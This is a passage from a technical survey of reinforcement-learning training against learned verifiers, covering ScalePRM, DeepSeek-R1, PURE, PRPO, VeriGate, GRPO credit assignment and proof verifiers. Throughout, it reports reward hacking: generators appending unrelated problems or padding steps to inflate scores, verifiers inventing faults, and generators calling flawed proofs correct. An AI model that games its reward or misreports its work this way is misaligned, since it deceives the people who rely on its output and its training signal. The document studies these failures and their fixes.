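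The observation is weak evidence about longer training. The generator went through at most five rounds, and in each one the researchers restarted from the original fine-tuned weights and reused the samples from earlier rounds, which probably kept the generator close to its starting point. They also reported the best of the five rounds, chosen by test accuracy, so the main results would not show a decline in later rounds. In GSM8K, bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer, which leaves fewer ways to earn a high score without solving the problem.

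Large training runs are much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest generator, so the penalty limited how fast the generator could change but not how far it could eventually move. That run used no trained verifier. If a similar run used one as the reward, the verifier would have to judge solutions very unlike the ones it was trained on.

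### How generators exploited the ScalePRM verifiers

Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator with GRPO against the verifiers they had built by repeated checking, without reference answers. The verifiers stayed fixed during training. In the basic version, the reward was 1 if the verifier's final verdict was "Yes" and 0 otherwise.

Without rules about the format of a solution, the generator learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier scored the appended problem and gave it full marks. With the two verifiers that scored each solution step, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With an outcome verifier, training went smoothly until about training step 400 and then collapsed, so a shorter run would have looked like a success. In all three cases, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly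 zero while the reward stayed high.

A simple format check stopped this. A solution earned a reward only if it contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

The researchers then tried to reward good steps as well. If the verifier accepts *k* of a solution's *n* steps and *y* is its final verdict, the reward was

0.4 × *k*/*n* + 0.6 × *y*.

A rejected solution with one bad step in five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the generator pads it to twenty steps with only one bad step, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. The generator learned to split simple arithmetic into more and more steps. One solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Reward and average step count rose together during training. When another scheme divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the generator packed whole solutions into a single step.

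Using only the final verdict as the reward removed the incentive to change the number of steps. A third scheme, which used step judgements only where they agreed with the verdict, also inflated step counts until the researchers apparently added a penalty for extra steps. It then scored slightly higher than the verdict alone on three benchmarks, at 44.0% against 41.1%.

Training the generator with a format check and the best verifier's verdict as reward raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on whether the final answer matched the reference. A fixed verifier can therefore be a useful reward, at least for a run of this length. Its advantage over reference answers is less certain, because some of the benchmarks are tiny and the verifier had learned from a larger model's judgements, which the other method did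 not use.

A verifier that is better at finding errors isn't always better to train against. The version that worked best in training explained each judgement and scored 65.7 on *ProcessBench*. A version that only printed its judgements scored 67.5, but the generator trained against it reached 44.1%, compared with 47.4% for the generator trained against the first version.

Rahman and colleagues also tried training the generator without a verifier by rewarding solutions that agreed with the majority of 16 samples. This worked about as well as using reference answers at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

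### DeepSeek's case against process verifiers

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a short account of why its developers gave up on process verifiers as rewards. They had three objections:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned process verifier "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the generator finds ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the verifier takes more computation and complicates the whole procedure.

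They accepted that process verifiers rank finished solutions and guide search well, but thought the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the added computation. They also noted that their failures didn't prove the approach unworkable.

For mathematics, programming and logic, they also avoided learned outcome verifiers and used rule-based checks instead. With these checks alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A trained verifier is therefore not necessary for large gains where a program can check the answer.

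The direct evidence for the third objection is weaker. The one case of reward hacking the paper plots involves a model trained to score the helpfulness of answers, not a process verifier. The reward from that model kept rising while the generator's performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tests this more directly. When a generator was trained to maximise a process verifier's combined step scores, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. "Inevitably" still seems too strong, given that simple format rules were enough in the ScalePRM experiments. But the researchers added those rules after seeing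 the exploits, and a longer run might have uncovered others.

### Using the lowest step score

One reply to the third objection is to combine step scores differently. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of future rewards. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0, and three trivial extra steps at 0.9 raise it to 4.7. PURE (Cheng et al., 2025) instead uses the lowest score, which stays at 0.2 however many good steps the generator adds.

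Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but a generator could still benefit from writing fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) object in *PRPO* that the minimum also discards most of the verifier's information, especially about good steps.

### Tying step rewards to the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on step rewards alone. Its solutions became shorter until it wrote meaningless fragments. They suggest that low scores early in a solution caused this. Such scores make the opening less likely, and good later steps can't make up for this if the generator rarely reaches them.

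Their method, PRPO, combines each step's score with the final result. The process verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. If they were spread evenly, their mean would be 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.289, so the advantage of a step with score *v* is

(*v* − 0.5) / 0.289 + (*R* − mean *R* of the group),

where *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, so the group mean is 0.25. A doubtful step that scores 0.3 gets −0.69 + 0.75 = 0.06 in a right solution and −0.69 − 0.25 = −0.94 in a wrong one. The right answer protects the step from being unlearned.

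With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, PRPO solved 64.4% of 500 MATH problems, PURE solved 64.2%, and GRPO with final answers only solved 61.2%. Both ways of using step scores seem to add about 3 points, and the one-problem difference between them is too small to show which is better.

The ablations in the same paper support two of DeepSeek's objections. PRPO divides a solution into steps at the five points where the generator's next output is most uncertain. Dividing it into equal parts instead reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 29.8%, and dividing it at random reduced accuracy to 2.4%. Because the results depend so heavily on where steps begin, PRPO has hardly solved the problem of defining a step. The verifier also increased the time for each training step from 47 to 81 seconds.

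*VeriGate* uses the process verifier only when final answers give no information. If all the solutions in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives GRPO no training signal. With a solve rate of 5% and groups of eight, this happens 0.95^8 ≈ 66% of the time. Before training, this happened on 46% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and on 83% of a harder set.

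When every solution in a group fails, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares that sum with the group average. When some solutions are right and others wrong, it uses only the final answers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 12% with a larger one.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that raises all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, has no effect on training. The proof doesn't cover tricks that help some solutions more than others. For example, if step scores are never negative, a solution with more steps gets larger sums, which could bring back the step inflation seen in the ScalePRM experiments.

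### The process reward inside GRPO

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that training on final answers already rewards individual steps. Suppose GRPO samples four solutions to the kennel problem. Three begin with the same sentence, "The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day", and two of those reach 147. The fourth begins differently and fails.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The shared sentence appears in three solutions, and its total advantage is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the sentence instead had its own reward, equal to the success rate of the solutions that contain it (2/3), its advantage would be (2/3 − 1/2) / 0.5 = 1/3 in each of the three solutions, and the total would again be 1.

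Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds in general, provided every token has equal weight in the loss and each batch is used for only one update. Solutions that share an opening act as rollouts from it, much like those *Math-Shepherd* uses to label steps. Shared openings were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In ordinary GRPO, an opening shared by many solutions has more influence on training than one shared by few, so the model can become less likely to produce a successful solution because others with the same opening failed. Training that corrects for the number of solutions sharing each part gave better results and reached peak accuracy about twice as fast.

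The theorem weakens the case for a separate process verifier, since training on final answers already assigns some credit to steps. But because the two calculations are identical, the hidden step reward contains no information beyond the final answers. Solutions have to match word for word to share a step, so once a solution diverges from all the others, each of its remaining tokens gets the same credit. Like rollout labels, the hidden reward measures the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. It also requires a way to grade the finished solution.

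### Proofs as the main case for a trained reward

Proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another DeepSeek project, trained a verifier to grade them. The paper came out ten months after the objections to process verifiers, but its verifier judges whole proofs, so it doesn't need a definition of a step.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. If the mathematicians' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, its reward is

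1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

as long as its response has the required format.

A verifier can exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score of 0 but justifying it with faults that don't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's written criticisms too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those scores by checking whether the faults are real and whether they justify the proof's score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier no longer gained by inventing faults.

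The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's own scores. However, the verifier had been trained to increase the meta-verifier's ratings, so some of the gain could come from criticisms that get higher ratings without being better.

The generator writes a proof followed by an evaluation of it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the evaluation, which depends on how closely the generator's mark matches the verifier's and on whether its criticisms are valid. A worthless proof can still earn 0.24 if the generator gives it 0, but earns nothing if the generator claims it is perfect. Shao and colleagues added the evaluation score because the generator had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults.

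### Keeping the proof verifier level with the generator

Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and training the generator so that the verifier could keep catching the generator's increasingly subtle mistakes. Each new generator started from the latest verifier, and each later verifier started from a model that could both verify and generate, so neither fell far behind the other.

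The verifier also needed labels for the new proofs. At first, mathematicians supplied them with the help of the verifier's own criticisms. The researchers then automated the process:

1. The verifier checks each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every check that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the checks with the lowest score survive this review, the proof gets that score. If no check finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

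This works because repeated checking finds faults that a single check usually misses. If one check finds a fault 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent checks will find it 96% of the time. Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find such faults more often on the first attempt. In the last two rounds, automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and in quality checks they agreed well with mathematicians' judgments.

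Repeated checks don't catch an error that the verifier can never detect. The proof still gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept the flawed argument. The generator and verifier share their weights, so they may well miss the same errors. Shao and colleagues don't report a run with a fixed verifier, so it's unclear how much retraining the verifier contributed.

In human grading, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 of its checks. This is good evidence that training against a proof verifier can produce valid proofs, not just persuasive ones.

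### Proof verifiers in 2026

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) used largely the same rewards to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped the self-evaluation part. The reward rose during training along with grades from a separate model, GPT-5.5, so the generator doesn't seem to have been exploiting its verifier. The full system, which combined three versions of Nemotron, scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

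Both the system's verifiers and an independent panel of models had estimated about 32 points, which was higher than the official score. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where human graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models shared a weakness, so a second model's approval is not enough to rule out exploitation.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs with a stricter check on its criticisms. Their meta-verifier is given an expert's analysis of the same proof and rewards the verifier for finding the same faults. With that analysis, the meta-verifier's judgments matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. The method requires an expert's analysis of every training proof, and the researchers had only about 2,000 expert annotations. They used the verifier to grade proofs, not to train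 a generator.

Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the verifier to reject everything. The researchers therefore had models repair some of them using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. The finished verifier accepts a proof only if all eight separate checks accept it. If each check independently accepted 60% of flawed proofs and 95% of valid ones, the verifier would accept about 2% of flawed proofs but only 66% of valid ones.

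Strong general models were much worse at rejecting bad proofs than at accepting good ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected 37.9% of invalid ones, although it was among the best at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, or 55.1% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose reasons matched the experts'. These proofs were selected to be hard to judge, so the rates would be better on ordinary ones. However, training a generator against such a judge would push it toward the flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

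Labels that don't come from language models could help with blind spots that the models share. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers for proofs in ordinary language, using step supervision grounded in the proof checker Lean. Lean rejects invalid arguments even when they sound plausible, but the supervision still depends on a faithful translation into Lean.
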